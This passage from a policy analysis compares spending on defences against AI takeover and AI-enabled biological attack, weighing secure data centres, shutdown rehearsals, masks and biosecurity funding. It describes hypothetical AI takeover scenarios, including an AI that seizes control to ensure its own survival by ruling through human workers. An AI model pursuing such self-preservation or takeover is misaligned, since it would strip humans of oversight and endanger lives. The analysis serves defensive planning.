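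Securing models and chips also reduces both risks. If a unit of effort on security cut D and S by a tenth each, it would gain 0.825 points in the case where a takeover is more likely and 1.0 in the case where a strike is more likely. In both cases it would gain more than biodefence that reduced only S. This advantage shrinks if companies willingly connect an AI to everything, or if somebody else releases an equally capable model.

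Prevention also reduces both risks, but it either works or it doesn't. Where a takeover is more likely, the total expected harm is 8.25 points. A unit of spending on prevention would match a unit spent against disempowerment if it raised the chance of stopping dangerous AI altogether by about 7.6 percentage points. Experts as sceptical as those Romanosky and colleagues surveyed would probably expect a much smaller increase from a single programme. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, no defence reduces D or S, and even a tiny chance of prevention is better than any defence.

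They therefore disagree with RAND largely about how far AI abilities will exceed human ones by the time of an attack. A planner who saw a 50 percent chance of a superintelligence that no defence could slow would value every defence half as much, and the required gain from prevention would fall from 7.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

### Cost, lead time and other benefits

The model's least realistic assumption is probably that one unit gives the same proportional reduction everywhere. *The four pillars* estimates that masks, safer buildings and early detection would cost the United States less than $1 billion, while government-owned data centres at the highest security level would cost tens of billions. Suppose the $1 billion cut S by 30 percent, and $30 billion of secure data centres cut D and S by 10 percent each. Where a takeover is more likely, the biodefence would gain 0.6 points for its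 $1 billion and the data centres less than 0.03 points per billion, so the difference in price matters far more here than the difference in probability.

Some measures against disempowerment also require little time or money. Officials can rehearse a shutdown in two hours, and a legislature can say in advance who has the authority to order one. Requiring separate approval for updates to police drones takes some staff time. Nobody has measured how much any of these would reduce the chance of a takeover, so a planner cannot yet compare them properly with masks.

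Measures also have to be ready in time. If the dangerous moment is equally likely to fall in any of the next ten years, a measure that takes one year to prepare has a 90 percent chance of being ready. One that takes six years has a 40 percent chance, so it must be more than twice as effective to be equally useful. Buying existing respirators is among the fastest options, and much faster than adding manual controls to old substations or designing new chips.

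How to divide effort also depends on which danger arrives first. If Lee is right that an AI could rule through human workers long before robots could replace them, an AI that wants to survive would have reason to seize control well before it had reason to kill everyone, so early spending should go towards preventing a takeover. A reckless AI would not follow this order, since it might need only a pathogen and a few willing helpers to kill everyone.

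Biodefence has the largest benefits unrelated to AI. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of a natural pandemic that kills 20 million people, and that better defences would halve the deaths. Those defences would save 100,000 lives a year on average, or two million over twenty years. Cutting S by a tenth would save the same number of people now alive if S were only about 0.24 percent. A government that considers AI extermination fanciful could therefore support the same purchases for public health reasons. Manual fallbacks would also help in storms and human cyberattacks, and safeguards against an AI capturing a government would also make a coup by people harder.

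### Present spending

Public figures for spending on defence are patchy, but it is clearly much smaller than spending on AI development. Jackson reports that American investment in developing advanced AI is already hundreds of billions of dollars a year and could eventually pass a trillion. At $365 billion a year, developers would spend $1 billion a day, which is more than *The four pillars* proposes spending to protect the whole United States with masks, safer buildings and early detection.

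Private investment in biosecurity is small compared with spending on AI. Among three young biosecurity companies, Valthos, which builds software for detecting and analysing biological threats, raised $30 million, Red Queen Bio, which designs treatments for engineered pathogens, raised $15 million, and Aclid, which screens DNA orders, raised $4 million. AI developers spend $365 billion a year, or about $49 million, the three companies' combined total, every 70 minutes. The companies expect to sell mainly to governments, since few private customers will pay to prevent a pandemic. But the US administration's 2026 budget proposal would cut $361 million from BARDA, the federal agency that pays for developing vaccines and treatments against such threats.

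One percent of $365 billion would be $3.65 billion a year. The first year's money could pay for the three cheap layers of biodefence and a $30 million plan for feeding people without industry, leaving more than $2.6 billion for securing models, training switch crews and rehearsing shutdowns. Governments would not have to choose between the two threats until the cheap measures ran out and the next step was to spend tens of billions of dollars on secure data centres, or a similar amount on shelters, stockpiles and vaccine factories.
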